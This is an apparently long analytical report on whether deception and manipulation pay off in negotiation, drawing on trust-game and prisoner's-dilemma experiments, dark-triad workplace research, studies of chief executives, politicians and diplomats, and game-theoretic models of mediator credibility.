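A penalty for lying is much easier to bear if it lasts one round rather than years. To find out how long distrust lasts, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (*Promises and lies*, 2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

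The partner was fictional and followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a message promising to return $12. Everyone therefore saw the same selfish behaviour followed by the same fair behaviour, but only half were also lied to.

The lies worked at first. Among people who received no later apology or promise, a statistical model estimated that the share who passed the money in round 2 was 35 percentage points higher with the lies than without them. By round 3 the two groups were equal. After that, people who had seen only selfish behaviour regained their trust as the partner kept returning money, while those who had been lied to fell further behind, by 15 points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. The estimated permanent gap is 37 points, but this extrapolates beyond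 the seven rounds and has an uncertainty range of about 4 to 70 points.

By these figures, a lie can stay profitable for several rounds. If the partner had been real, the extra trust in round 2 would have been worth about $6.30 (35% of $18). The lost trust would have cost about $1.35 in round 4, $2.70 in round 5 and $3.24 in round 6 (a share of the $9 that the partner kept in each fair round). These losses would have wiped out the gain by round 6, but a partner who moved on after four or five rounds would have come out ahead.

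Promises and apologies did little to repair the damage after a lie. Before round 3, some participants received a message from their partner promising to return $9 every time. This raised the share passing money in that round by 58 percentage points among people who hadn't been lied to, but by only about 7 among those who had. An apology without a promise made little difference to either group.

That may be partly because the apology admitted to "trying taking so much" and gave no explanation. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologising worked better than denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. If the same is true of negotiators, one who is caught lying has a reason to lie again by denying it.

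Trust may be even harder to repair outside the laboratory. In this game, participants who kept their $6 still learned what the partner would have returned, so they kept seeing evidence that the partner had changed. In real life, someone who refuses to deal with a former liar never sees this evidence. But a real partner can choose what to say. In the two trust games of *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, people who had broken promises in the first game offered apologies and more generous promises in the second. Investing still paid off on average in both games, perhaps because fewer than one in five of those trusted in the first game had broken a promise.

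Replacing the model's permanent break with these milder penalties greatly lowers the threshold for a single lie. With *s* = 10, *δ* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, the threshold was 9. If a discovered lie costs 37% of all later earnings with that partner, the threshold falls to about 3.3. If it costs 58% of earnings in the next round only, roughly what the exposed deceivers lost in the ultimatum game, the threshold falls to about 0.5. So the model probably makes lying look less profitable than it often is, unless the victim can easily find someone else to deal with.

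### Cheating a forgiving partner

Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas show a similar effect of forgiveness. Players in these games don't negotiate or make promises, so they can cheat but not lie. In Testori, Harris and colleagues' *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 192 people each imagined running an electronics shop next to a competitor. In each of 30 rounds, they chose a standard price or a sale price. Each shop made a 30% profit if both kept the standard price, and 20% if both held a sale. If only one held a sale, it made 40% and the other made 10%.

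The competitor was a computer that retaliated only after the player held a sale two rounds in a row, and went back to the standard price as soon as the player did. In the last two rounds it always held a sale. A player who cooperated throughout would earn 860 points in profit, and one who always held a sale would earn only 640. But a player who alternated between the standard price and the sale price would never trigger retaliation and would earn about 1,010.

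So cheating can earn more than steady cooperation even when the other side sees every instance of it, as long as the cheater stops in time. Against a stricter competitor that copied the player's last move, alternating between cheating and cooperating would earn an average of 25 per round, less than the 30 from steady cooperation. A cheater's earnings depend a lot on how much cheating the other side tolerates before retaliating.

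People with psychopathic traits were not clearly better at finding such a strategy. Holding a sale every time was by far the most common approach and fitted about 55% of players. Players who scored higher on fearless dominance, the bold and socially confident side of psychopathy, cooperated slightly less (correlation −0.17). Impulsivity and narcissism made no significant difference. Coldhearted players were somewhat more likely to follow one tolerant strategy and less likely to follow another, a pattern that is hard to interpret and could easily be due to chance.

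*When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* found no overall effect, possibly because 165 of its 314 participants were sure, correctly, that they were playing against a computer. People may not treat a computer as they would treat a person. The paper also cites inconsistent results from more extreme groups. A 1976 study of 32 male psychopaths found that they could cooperate over 60 rounds and predict what their partner would do, while a 2008 study found that criminal psychopaths in a high-security hospital chose selfish strategies more often than healthy adults.

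Even if dark traits reliably predicted cheating, that wouldn't show that people with those traits earn more. In the electronics game, someone who cheated in half the rounds could do better or worse than a steady cooperator, depending on when they cheated. High Machs are supposed to excel at choosing when to cheat, but we can't tell whether they do from how often they cooperate.

### Reputation and the chance of discovery

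The model also assumes that only Ben punishes Ana. If he warns two other people who would each have given her as much business as he did, the threshold at *p* = 0.1 rises from 9 to 27. Even a lie that doubled her earnings for the round would then lose her money on average.

In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) paired relatively inexperienced negotiators with more expert ones to negotiate by email. They told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in claiming value, a reputation the researchers had invented. These novices judged their counterpart's intentions more negatively, used more competitive tactics and did less to look for joint gains, so the pair created less value. Experts claimed more value than novices only when they did not have this reputation.

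The warning was about hard bargaining, not dishonesty. A reputation for lying would probably do more harm, though the experiment didn't test this. The result also means that skill at claiming value is most useful when other people don't know the negotiator has it. Good negotiators therefore have a reason to hide their skill, and hiding it is a mild form of deception.

A liar who escapes detection may keep the benefits of a good relationship along with the gains from the lie. In the two-round negotiation study by Curhan and colleagues, people's feelings after the first round predicted whether they wanted to deal with the same counterpart again, but their economic results did not. Ben may therefore happily come back to Ana after a bad deal, as long as he enjoyed the negotiation. Similarly, the deceived landowners were about as willing to deal again as those who had heard the truth, until the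 researchers told them what the buyer had planned.

The chance of discovery is therefore crucial, but we can't estimate it from these experiments. In the land sale and the ultimatum game, the researchers decided who would learn the truth, and in the trust game every broken promise was obvious within minutes. Outside the laboratory, the chance must depend heavily on what the lie is about. A buyer who lies about plans for a piece of land will be found out when construction starts. But Ben has no obvious way to check how much Ana wanted the equipment, or whether she ever meant to wait until December. For lies like those, a chance of discovery below 1.9% seems realistic.

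## Careers in business, law, politics and diplomacy

Over a career, colleagues and rivals have years to find out who has been lying to them, so career records might show whether manipulation helps people succeed outside the laboratory. But few career outcomes measure negotiating skill. The price a company pays for a rival and the severance package an executive gets come directly from bargaining, but promotions and performance reviews also reflect competence, hard work and luck, so an excellent negotiator can have a mediocre career.

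### Job performance and misconduct

Most of the evidence concerns these general outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2012), the review that found the three dark traits to be distinct, pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people. It covered how well people did their jobs and misconduct, meaning deliberately harmful behaviour at work such as bullying or sabotage. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

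| Trait | Job performance | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Together the three traits explained about 1% of the variation in job performance and 28% of the variation in misconduct. The 28% figure is less reliable than it looks, because psychopathy was associated with *less* misconduct once the researchers controlled for the other two traits. They thought this was probably a statistical artefact.

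People who score high on Machiavellianism therefore seem to break more rules at work without doing their jobs any better. They may do better in some jobs than in others, since the researchers estimated that the correlation between Machiavellianism and performance ranges from about −0.19 to 0.08 across most settings. But even a correlation of 0.08 would explain less than 1% of the variation in performance. The researchers had expected high scorers to do relatively well in positions of authority, but found no sign of it.

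These averages are weak evidence about bargaining, because most of the people in the review did not bargain for a living. Of the 146 samples with data on performance or misconduct, 60 came from law enforcement, 11 from sales and marketing, and 11 from management. One study covered 44 hostage negotiators, too few to distinguish a moderate advantage from a moderate disadvantage.

A newer meta-analysis by Lenke Roth and Ute-Christine Klehe covers only psychopathy, across 166 samples and 49,350 people. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits did their tasks less well, helped colleagues less and misbehaved more. Most of the damage came from the impulsive, hostile side of psychopathy, and less from the cold, calculating side, which is closer to the popular idea of a manipulator.

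### Rising to power

Power can make people more unpleasant, so researchers who want to know whether unpleasant people get ahead need to measure their personalities beforehand. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in *People with disagreeable personalities*. They found former students who had taken personality tests at American universities at least ten years earlier, and about 14 years earlier on average, and asked about their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank.

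Disagreeableness had almost no relationship with power in the first study, of 457 people (a standardised effect of 0.05), or in the second, which had 214 people and ratings from 540 of their co-workers (0.02). The combined estimate is roughly 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.11, so a large advantage is very unlikely. Extraverts did gain power, with effects of about 0.25 and 0.24. Disagreeable people had no advantage even in organisations with combative cultures.

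The second study also suggests why. Participants and their co-workers rated the participants' behaviour, and power correlated with all four kinds they rated: intimidating others (0.21), being caring and generous (0.36), competence (0.45), and "political" behaviour such as building alliances with influential people (0.49). Disagreeable people were more intimidating than others but less generous, and the two effects on power roughly cancelled out.

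Of these four behaviours, building alliances is the closest to negotiation, and Anderson and colleagues specify that it need not involve exploiting anyone. It had the strongest link with power, and disagreeable people did no more of it than others (−0.09). But the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so the power could have come first. People may want to ally with someone who is already powerful, and may describe a colleague as good at office politics because that colleague is successful.

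Disagreeableness is also a broad trait that includes rudeness and quarrelling. A patient manipulator who is pleasant to everyone might not score high on it, so the study is better evidence about bullies than about manipulators of this kind.

### Chief executives and their firms' costs

The best evidence that Machiavellianism is an advantage comes from chief executives of large companies. They have little reason to answer questionnaires about how manipulative they are, and Burnam and Petrenko, in *Machiavellianism Isn't (Always) A Bad Thing* (2022), doubt that a Machiavellian chief executive's answers could be trusted. So for *Bargaining your way to success* (2022), Recendes, Aime, Hill and Petrenko asked trained psychology professionals to rate the Machiavellianism of 198 chief executives from public videos. All of them ran companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, between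 2000 and 2011.

In a summary for the journal's publisher, Bahr reports that companies with more Machiavellian chief executives paid about $101 million less to produce their goods and $36 million less in interest on debt. Together these savings came to 6.6% of the average company's net income.

A chief executive doesn't personally haggle over most of these costs, but the researchers attributed 32% of the variation in production costs and 22% of the variation in financing costs to who held the job. They think a boss who cares about winning every transaction creates a culture of hard bargaining further down. Burnam and Petrenko's example is Boeing, where Dennis Muilenburg pressed suppliers for bigger price cuts as chief executive, and the head of supply chain management then told suppliers there was a "tremendous opportunity" to take out more costs.

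Acquisitions are a better test of negotiation because chief executives are closely involved in them. A buyer usually has to offer more than a company's market value, and the extra is called the acquisition premium. Across 186 acquisitions, premiums were about 12% lower under high-Mach chief executives, a saving of roughly $157 million, or 3.6%, on the average deal. That would mean a premium of about 26% of the deal instead of about 30%.

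This looks like successful value claiming, since each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the other company's shareholders don't get, but it isn't necessarily manipulation. Bahr partly attributes the lower premiums to high Machs' distrust of people, which leads them to gather more information before they bargain, as an honest negotiator could also do. High Machs might also choose cheaper targets, or walk away from expensive deals that others would have completed.

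Causation is also hard to establish, because boards choose chief executives to suit their plans. A board that wants to cut costs may hire someone with a reputation for ruthlessness, and costs may then fall partly because the board was determined to cut them. The raters' impressions could also reflect a chief executive's fame. In slides describing an earlier study of narcissism, Aime (2016) says the team chose or edited videos to leave out people's names, but raters may still recognise a famous face.

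Lower costs also don't guarantee better performance. In a master's thesis on 97 chief executives of S&P 500 companies, Sula (2022) found that firms with more Machiavellian chief executives performed worse, especially where those executives had more freedom to act. The two findings are compatible, because a company that pushes its suppliers for lower prices may get worse parts or lose its best partners, and a boss who distrusts everyone may miss deals that would have benefited both sides.

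Some of the bargaining is also at the company's expense. In *Chief Executive Officer (CEO) Machiavellianism and Executive Pay*, Recendes, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that more Machiavellian chief executives received higher total and severance pay, and that their top managers earned more too. They suggest that paying these managers well makes them loyal and narrows the gap between their pay and the chief executive's, which gives the chief executive an argument for a raise. Pay is one of the few career outcomes that people negotiate for themselves, so this is fairly direct evidence that more Machiavellian people claim more value. But a board may also pay a chief executive more for having cut costs, without any manipulation.

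### Salespeople

Sales figures reflect negotiation more directly than most measures of performance do, though they also depend on finding customers and having something good to sell. Satornino, Allen and colleagues followed salespeople over time in *How Dark Personality Traits Impact Sales Performance*. Those high in narcissism or psychopathy sold more at first but later lost their advantage. Those high in Machiavellianism benefited little early on and more in the long run.

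The early gains and later losses fit the experiments on repeated negotiation, in which a deceiver profits until the other side finds out. In a second study, the researchers measured how easily news about a salesperson's conduct could spread to friends of friends. Where news spread easily, salespeople high in narcissism or psychopathy sold less in later periods, while those high in Machiavellianism sold more.

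If high Machs were mistreating people, they should have done worse where people learn how others have behaved. Perhaps they care about their reputations and behave well when others are likely to hear about it. That would mean they are good at judging when manipulation will benefit them, as Christie and Geis's theory implies. Or they may be good at influencing what others hear.

The network in this study consisted of colleagues, though, so the results may have little to do with customers. The researchers argue that salespeople with dark personality traits gain from the cooperation of unsuspecting peers, and help from colleagues can increase a person's sales without making them a better negotiator. The long-run advantage of Machiavellianism could also arise partly because unsuccessful Machiavellians leave. If six out of ten fail and quit in their first two years, the remaining four will look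 impressive in year five even if Machiavellianism never helped anyone sell.

### Negotiators with a record of success

A more direct approach is to watch people who negotiate well for a living. Few researchers have tried this because real negotiators are reluctant to be observed and both sides have to consent, as Rackham and Carlisle (1978) point out in *The Effective Negotiator*.

*The Behaviour of Successful Negotiators*, a later account by Huthwaite, the sales-training company behind the research, describes 49 skilled negotiators observed in 103 sessions. Seventeen of the negotiators represented unions, 12 represented management in labour disputes, 11 negotiated contracts, and 9 did other work. All 49 had a record of significant success, both sides rated them as effective, and few of their agreements had failed during implementation. The researchers compared them with "average" negotiators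 who didn't meet these standards or whose records were unknown.

The two groups said they spent about the same time preparing, but skilled negotiators considered more possible outcomes and gave more than three times as much attention to common ground. They were more likely to plan for a range of acceptable results than for a single figure. Neither group thought much about the long term, which was the subject of about 8.5% of skilled negotiators' planning comments and about 4% of average negotiators'.

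During negotiations, skilled negotiators asked more questions and checked more often that both sides had understood each other. They avoided calling their own offers "generous" or "fair", words that irritate people without persuading them. They were also slower to answer a proposal with one of their own. In practice exercises, the other side recognised a proposal as a proposal 87% of the time, but only 61% when it came straight after one of theirs. Average negotiators were more than three times as likely to get into exchanges of attack and defence. When skilled negotiators did attack, the observers had the impression that they attacked hard and without warning.

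Most of this looks like honest problem-solving. In one respect, the average negotiators were more deceptive than the skilled ones. They often left points ambiguous on purpose because they feared that clarity would lose them the agreement, while skilled negotiators preferred to settle such points before signing.

But a manipulator could also use several of the skilled negotiators' habits. Huthwaite notes that asking questions gives a negotiator control of the discussion and leaves the other side less time to think. Skilled negotiators gave fewer reasons for each argument, because the other side will attack the weakest one, and they talked more about their own feelings and motives. Such talk makes a negotiator seem open even if it is insincere, and the observers couldn't tell whether it was sincere.

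The study can't show that successful negotiators are honest, because the researchers partly built honesty into their definition of success. They required a long record to avoid favouring people who win by "tricks or deceptions". They also required approval from both sides and agreements that lasted, which would remove most negotiators whose lies were discovered, but a manipulator whose victims never found out could still have qualified.

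The need for consent filtered the sample further. Negotiators asked the researchers to leave at least about 20 times, and anyone planning to lie would have had the most reason to ask. Those who let the researchers stay may have behaved better than usual.

Well over half of the 49 worked in labour relations, where the same union and managers usually meet again and again. Honesty ought to help negotiators most in that situation. A study of people who sell used cars to strangers might have found different habits among the most successful.

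### What opposing lawyers notice

Lawyers negotiate often, and their opponents are experienced enough to judge them. *Shattering Negotiation Myths* (Schneider, 2002) asked lawyers to describe how other lawyers negotiated and rate how effective they were. The respondents considered problem-solving highly effective and thought well of negotiators who were both assertive and empathetic. They described ineffective negotiators as stubborn, arrogant and egotistical. Adversarial lawyers who were also unethical seemed even less effective to them.

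An earlier survey by Gerald Williams had similar results. According to *Negotiator Styles in Bargaining*, lawyers rated 3% of cooperative problem-solvers as ineffective, compared with 33% of competitive, adversarial negotiators.

These are ratings of effectiveness, not results, and the rater was often on the losing side. A lawyer may not want to admit that an unpleasant opponent did well, and may call a polite one effective even if the terms were ordinary.

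A bigger problem with using the surveys to judge manipulation is that they count undetected deceivers as ethical. Suppose 50 lawyers are honest and 50 deceive their opponents, but only the 20 clumsiest deceivers are caught. Their opponents would rate 80 lawyers as ethical and 20 as unethical. The unethical group would contain only clumsy deceivers and would get poor ratings, while the 30 best deceivers would raise the average of the group rated ethical. Lying would look ineffective even if those 30 got better deals than anyone else.

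Some researchers think many lawyers are like those 30. A summary by the Resolution Systems Institute describes evidence that many negotiators who call themselves cooperative problem-solvers use a mixture of the two styles. They respect their opponents and know that satisfying the other side's needs is in their own interest, but they are also manipulative. If this is right, dividing negotiators into friendly problem-solvers and hostile manipulators leaves out the people who are good at both. Opponents would find their manipulation especially hard to spot, because they are polite and offer something of value.

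### How reaching the top distorts the record

Studies of successful people have another problem, even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose every manager who is charming or ruthless reaches the top, and no one else does. The table shows two invented groups of 100 managers.

| Managers | Traits unrelated | Traits usually go together | Reach the top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming and ruthless | 25 | 40 | Yes |
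| Charming only | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Ruthless only | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Neither | 25 | 40 | No |
| Correlation among all 100 | 0 | 0.60 | |
| Correlation among those at the top | −0.50 | −0.20 | |

Charm and ruthlessness are unrelated among managers in general. But at the top, the managers who lack charm are all ruthless, because those with neither trait don't get that far. Only half of the charming managers there are ruthless. A researcher who studied only top managers would therefore conclude that charming managers tend to be less ruthless.

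In the second group, charm and ruthlessness have a correlation of 0.60, but selection turns this into a negative correlation of −0.20 among people at the top. The same could happen with skill at honest negotiation and skill at manipulation. If either skill can get someone a senior post, senior people will seem to specialise in one or the other, even if the two skills are strongly correlated in everyone else.

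Selection can also hide a link by removing variation. If a profession admits only people who are both charming and ruthless, a study of its members can't show how the traits are related or whether they help.

Comparing people at the top with the general population doesn't solve the problem. Bahr mentions that dark traits are nearly three times as common on corporate boards as elsewhere. The traits may help people get onto boards, but people with these traits may also want such positions more, or sitting on a board may bring out the traits. The follow-up of former students is better evidence because the researchers measured personality first and included people who never rose. It has a milder selection problem, since everyone in it had got into a good university and chosen to reply.

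### Senators and presidents

Political careers depend more openly on bargaining than most, but politicians are a very heavily selected group. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings don't directly address elections, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have more trouble keeping the alliances they need.

Leanne ten Brinke, who led the business-sale experiment, and colleagues studied alliances of this kind in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016). They coded the nonverbal behaviour of 151 senators in recorded speeches for signs of virtues, such as courage and wisdom, and of vices, such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They measured influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored a senator's bills. Senators who displayed virtues became more influential after taking leadership positions, while those who displayed vices did not. Signs of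 psychopathy in particular were associated with a loss of influence.

Winning co-sponsors takes persuasion, so this outcome is closer to negotiation than winning office is. It is still a rough measure, because adding a name to a bill takes little effort and the number of names doesn't show what the senator conceded to get them. The coding also depends on what senators let people see. A senator who is good at manipulation would presumably know how to look courageous on camera, and the researchers would have counted that appearance as a virtue.

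Studies of American presidents have reached different conclusions about Machiavellianism. Dean Keith Simonton (1986), in *Presidential Personality*, had people rate anonymous character descriptions of 39 presidents, drawn from biographies. Machiavellianism was one of the 14 dimensions that emerged, but intellectual brilliance best predicted a president's reputation for greatness. Ronald Deluga (2001), in *American Presidential Machiavellianism*, also used anonymous profiles and found that presidents rated as more Machiavellian scored higher on charisma and rated performance.

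With only 39 presidents, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, and a different rating scale could easily move a result above or below that threshold. Hindsight can also affect the ratings even with the names removed, because biographers know how each presidency turned out. They may describe the same behaviour as shrewd in a president who got his laws passed and devious in one who failed, so a link between Machiavellianism and performance could come partly from how biographers write about success.

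Neither presidential study isolates bargaining. Historians' ratings of presidents also reflect wars, the economy and how long the president held office.

### Honesty between states

Negotiating is a diplomat's main job, but researchers can't give all diplomats the same deal and compare scores. The literature consists mostly of historical cases and theories about incentives. *Diplomacy's Value* (Rathbun, 2014) distinguishes three styles. In coercive bargaining, diplomats rely on threats and concede as little as possible. In reasoned dialogue, they are open about their interests and look for terms that suit both sides. In pragmatic statecraft, they are more flexible and concede lesser matters to protect vital ones.

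Rathbun argues that results depend on the combination of negotiating styles the countries use, as well as on how powerful they are. The styles of reasoned dialogue and coercive bargaining correspond to what this report calls creating value and claiming value. One of his main cases is the 1920s negotiation between Britain, France and Germany that produced the Locarno treaties, in which Germany accepted its western borders. His argument resembles what experimenters found about openness and joint gains, but a handful of cases can't rule out other explanations. For example, diplomats may choose to be open because they already see that a deal is possible.

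Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) explains why states might be honest even when their interests conflict. A state with a reputation for honesty can say that an issue is vital and be believed, so it can get its way without fighting. To keep that reputation, it has to concede some minor issues that it might have won by bluffing. In effect, states trade issues over time, much as Ana and Ben traded the clients for the equipment.

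An invented example shows the incentive. A country has a series of disputes with a neighbour. Each dispute is worth 50 points to the neighbour and is equally likely to be worth 80 (vital) or 20 (minor) to the country. If the neighbour believes what the country says about the stakes, the country wins the vital disputes and concedes the minor ones, averaging 40 points per dispute. If the neighbour ignores it and each side wins half the time regardless of the stakes, the country averages 25. Being believed is therefore worth an average of 15 points per dispute.

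Bluffing over a minor dispute would gain the country 20 points. If it values each future dispute at 0.9 times the one before, as Ana did in the earlier model, its reputation is worth 15 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 135 points, and bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 15% (20/135). If it values each future dispute at half the one before, its reputation is worth only 15 points, and bluffing is worthwhile even if exposure is certain. A leader who expects to lose office soon may therefore be more willing to bluff than the country's long-term interests justify.

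Sartori's best-known case is China's failure to keep American forces out of North Korea in 1950. China warned that it would enter the war, and the United States didn't take the warning seriously enough. Sartori attributes this partly to China's failure to carry out earlier threats over Taiwan. Other explanations are possible, including American overconfidence, so the case illustrates her theory but doesn't test it well.

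John Mearsheimer (2011), in *Why Leaders Lie*, agrees that leaders seldom lie to one another but gives a different reason. States distrust each other too much to take important claims about security on faith, even though a successful lie would be most valuable there. They trust each other more on matters such as trade, but a lie usually gains less and can spoil future cooperation. He argues that leaders lie more often to their own citizens, who are more inclined to trust them.

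Sartori and Mearsheimer therefore disagree about how much diplomatic statements achieve. Sartori argues that states are honest because they want other states to keep believing them, while Mearsheimer argues that leaders often don't lie about security because they don't expect anyone to believe them. Both explain honesty by incentives, so a diplomat who rarely lies might still be very good at it when the stakes are high enough.

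Mearsheimer could count only the lies that have since come to light, and the most skilful ones may still be recorded as facts. He also distinguishes lying from concealment and from "spinning", which means stressing the facts that help one's case and playing down the rest, and he considers both more common than lying. Some of what he excludes from lying would count as manipulation in this report, for instance when a government keeps quiet about a weapons programme so that a rival will sign a treaty it would otherwise refuse.

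## Honest, biased and deceptive mediators in theory and experiment

Unlike a state, which can still use its army if other states don't believe it, many mediators have no army, money or legal authority. They can offer the parties only information and advice, which are useless unless the parties believe them.

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade its generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it wouldn't. The warning was true, but the mediation failed. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that Argentina had a good reason to ignore Haig, and would also have had a reason to ignore a mediator who wanted only peace.

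### A mediator who wants only peace

A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows why. A country holds disputed territory worth 100 points. It can concede some of it and keep 60, or it can hold firm. If its rival is weak, the rival backs down and the country keeps all 100. If its rival is resolved, they fight and the country ends up with 30. When the chance of a resolved rival is *p*, holding firm is worth

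100(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 100 − 70*p*

This is more than 60 when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If *p* is 40%, for example, the country holds firm, averages 72 points, and goes to war 40% of the time.

Now suppose a mediator has her own evidence about the rival, perhaps from an intelligence service, and this evidence is right 90% of the time. If it points to a resolved rival, the chance that the rival will fight is 86%, and the country should concede. If it points to a weak rival, the chance is only 7%, and the country should hold firm.

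| What the mediator does | What the country does | Chance of war | Country's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, or the country ignores her | Always holds firm | 40% | 72 |
| Reports her evidence honestly, and the country believes her | Follows the report | 4% | 80 |
| Always says "resolved", and the country believes her | Always concedes | 0% | 60 |

A mediator who reported her evidence honestly would help a lot if the country believed her. But a mediator who cares only about preventing war will say the rival is "resolved" even when her evidence points to a weak one, because the country would still run a 7% risk of war by holding firm and none by conceding. A country that understands this will ignore her, and war will follow 40% of the time, the same as with no mediator.

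A mediator who favours the rival has the same problem, because she wants the country to concede whether or not the rival would fight. Haig was in this position. He tried to act impartially but admitted that he sympathised with the British.

A mediator who shares the country's interests, by contrast, has no reason to frighten it into conceding when her evidence points to a weak rival, because holding firm is then worth about 95 points to the country and conceding is worth 60. The country can therefore believe her when she says "resolved". Kydd uses this to explain why the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin succeeded in 1999. Russia was known to side with Serbia, and after the Russians warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, he accepted NATO's terms.

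The two cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. NATO had been bombing Serbia for months, which gave Milosevic other reasons to concede. Kydd also cites a different account, in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion wasn't important.

A mediator who sides only partly with the country can still be honest. Suppose she counts a war as a loss of 100 points. When her evidence suggests that the rival is weak, telling the truth raises her expected loss from war by about 7 points and gains the country about 35. She will therefore be honest if she values the country's points at least a fifth as much as the country does. In Kydd's formulas, this minimum bias shrinks towards zero as her evidence gets more accurate, because when she is almost certain that the rival will back down, she gains almost nothing by lying. Her bias also has an upper limit, because a mediator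 who wanted the territory much more than the country did might hide a real danger of war.

Good mediators of this kind may be rare. Haig judged British intentions well because he had long worked with British officials, but that history also gave Argentina reason to distrust him. A mediator can't find out whether the rival will fight by asking it, because a weak rival has good reason to say yes.

### If the parties misjudge the mediator

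Kydd assumes the country knows what the mediator wants and draws the right conclusion. Real people may not, and the lying experiments suggest they are poor at spotting lies. A mediator who seems sincere might therefore say "resolved" every time and succeed.

She would prevent every war, as the last row of the table shows, while the honest mediator would fail in 4% of cases. But the country would average 60 points, 20 fewer than with an honest mediator and 12 fewer than if it had ignored her. So skill at manipulation can make someone look like a better mediator to anyone who judges by how often war is prevented, as long as the parties don't understand her motives.

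### Two meanings of neutrality

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Rauchhaus agrees that mediators help mainly by providing information about what each side would accept, but his model and his statistical analysis of conflicts both suggest that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) explains that much of the disagreement is about definitions. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care how the parties divide the territory, while Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome somewhere between the settlements on offer. Because Rauchhaus's mediator would dislike a lopsided deal, it has a reason to tell the truth that Kydd's lacks.

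Alastair Smith and Allan Stam (2003) studied information about the two sides' military power rather than their resolve. According to Kydd, they found, as he did, that parties would not believe a mediator who simply prefers peace. They also found that biased mediators lack credibility, but they considered only biased mediators who care about which side wins and not about the cost of war. Kydd thinks a mediator who favours a side and also wants to avoid a war can succeed.

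None of the models supports the idea that wanting peace is enough to make a mediator believable when the parties have only her word to go on.

### Vouching for both sides

Sometimes each side fears that the other will cheat, even though neither doubts the other's resolve. For example, two armies may both want to disarm, but neither wants to be the only one that does. A mediator who knows something about each side's intentions can then help by vouching for each side to the other.

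Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that bias makes it harder for a mediator to build trust if she works with the two sides only once. A mediator who favours one side can honestly warn it about the other. But she would be happy for the other side to disarm while her favourite cheats, so she will vouch for her favourite whatever she knows about it. A mediator who cares only about getting both sides to cooperate will vouch for both.

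To be believable to both sides, she has to prefer no deal to a deal in which either side cheats the other. Suppose she values a successful deal at 10 points, no deal at 0 and a betrayal at −20. If only one army's honesty is in doubt and the chance that it will keep its word is *h*, she gains from vouching for it only when

10*h* − 20(1 − *h*) > 0

That requires *h* to be above two-thirds, so the other army learns something useful from her approval. If a betrayal were worth 0 to her, the same as no deal, she would vouch for every army that had any chance of keeping its word.

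This result is consistent with the earlier one because the mediator has a different job in each. A mediator who warns one side about its rival needs to care about that side's interests, while one who vouches for each side to the other needs to want neither to be exploited, which Kydd describes as being, in a sense, biased towards both. A mediator who would say anything to avoid a war is no use for either job. Kydd notes that when George Mitchell began mediating in Northern Ireland, he assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Taken literally, that should have made them less willing to rely on him.

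### Repeated cases and what the parties can check

A mediator who expects more work has another reason to be honest. In Kydd's repeated model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheated. A mediator who is slightly biased, or who doesn't mind betrayals, may therefore tell the truth to protect her reputation. A mediator who is too biased still isn't credible, because she values helping her favourite now more than getting future work.

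The same reasoning can make a neutral mediator honest about resolve. In the earlier example, a mediator reduces the chance of war from 40% to 4% if clients believe her, so each future case in which they do prevents 0.36 wars on average. If she values each case at 0.9 times the one before, as Ana did in the model of repeated lying, her reputation is worth 0.36 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 3.24 wars prevented. Saying "resolved" when her evidence points to a weak rival prevents only 0.07 wars. She should therefore be honest if lying carries more than about a 2% chance that she is caught and never believed again.

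If she values each case only half as much as the one before, the chance has to be above 19%. In her last case, fear of losing her reputation gives her no reason to be honest. Kydd mentions President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who would have gained enormously from a settlement between the Israelis and Palestinians and had little prospect of mediating anything so important again. He expects United Nations officials, and countries that specialise in mediation, such as those in Scandinavia, to care more about their reputations.

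Even 2% may be hard to reach, because the lie that a peace-loving mediator wants to tell tends to prevent the war that would test it. If she says the rival is resolved and the country concedes, the rival never has to show whether it would have fought. Evidence of the lie would have to come from somewhere else, such as an official who talks or an archive that opens decades later. If she instead calls a resolved rival weak, war breaks out and everyone knows she was wrong. False vouching is also easier to catch, provided the other side can see the cheating.

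The parties also have to distinguish lies from mistakes. Since the mediator's evidence is wrong 10% of the time, about one in seven of her honest warnings would be false. If the parties dismissed her after a single false warning, they would soon dismiss an honest mediator.

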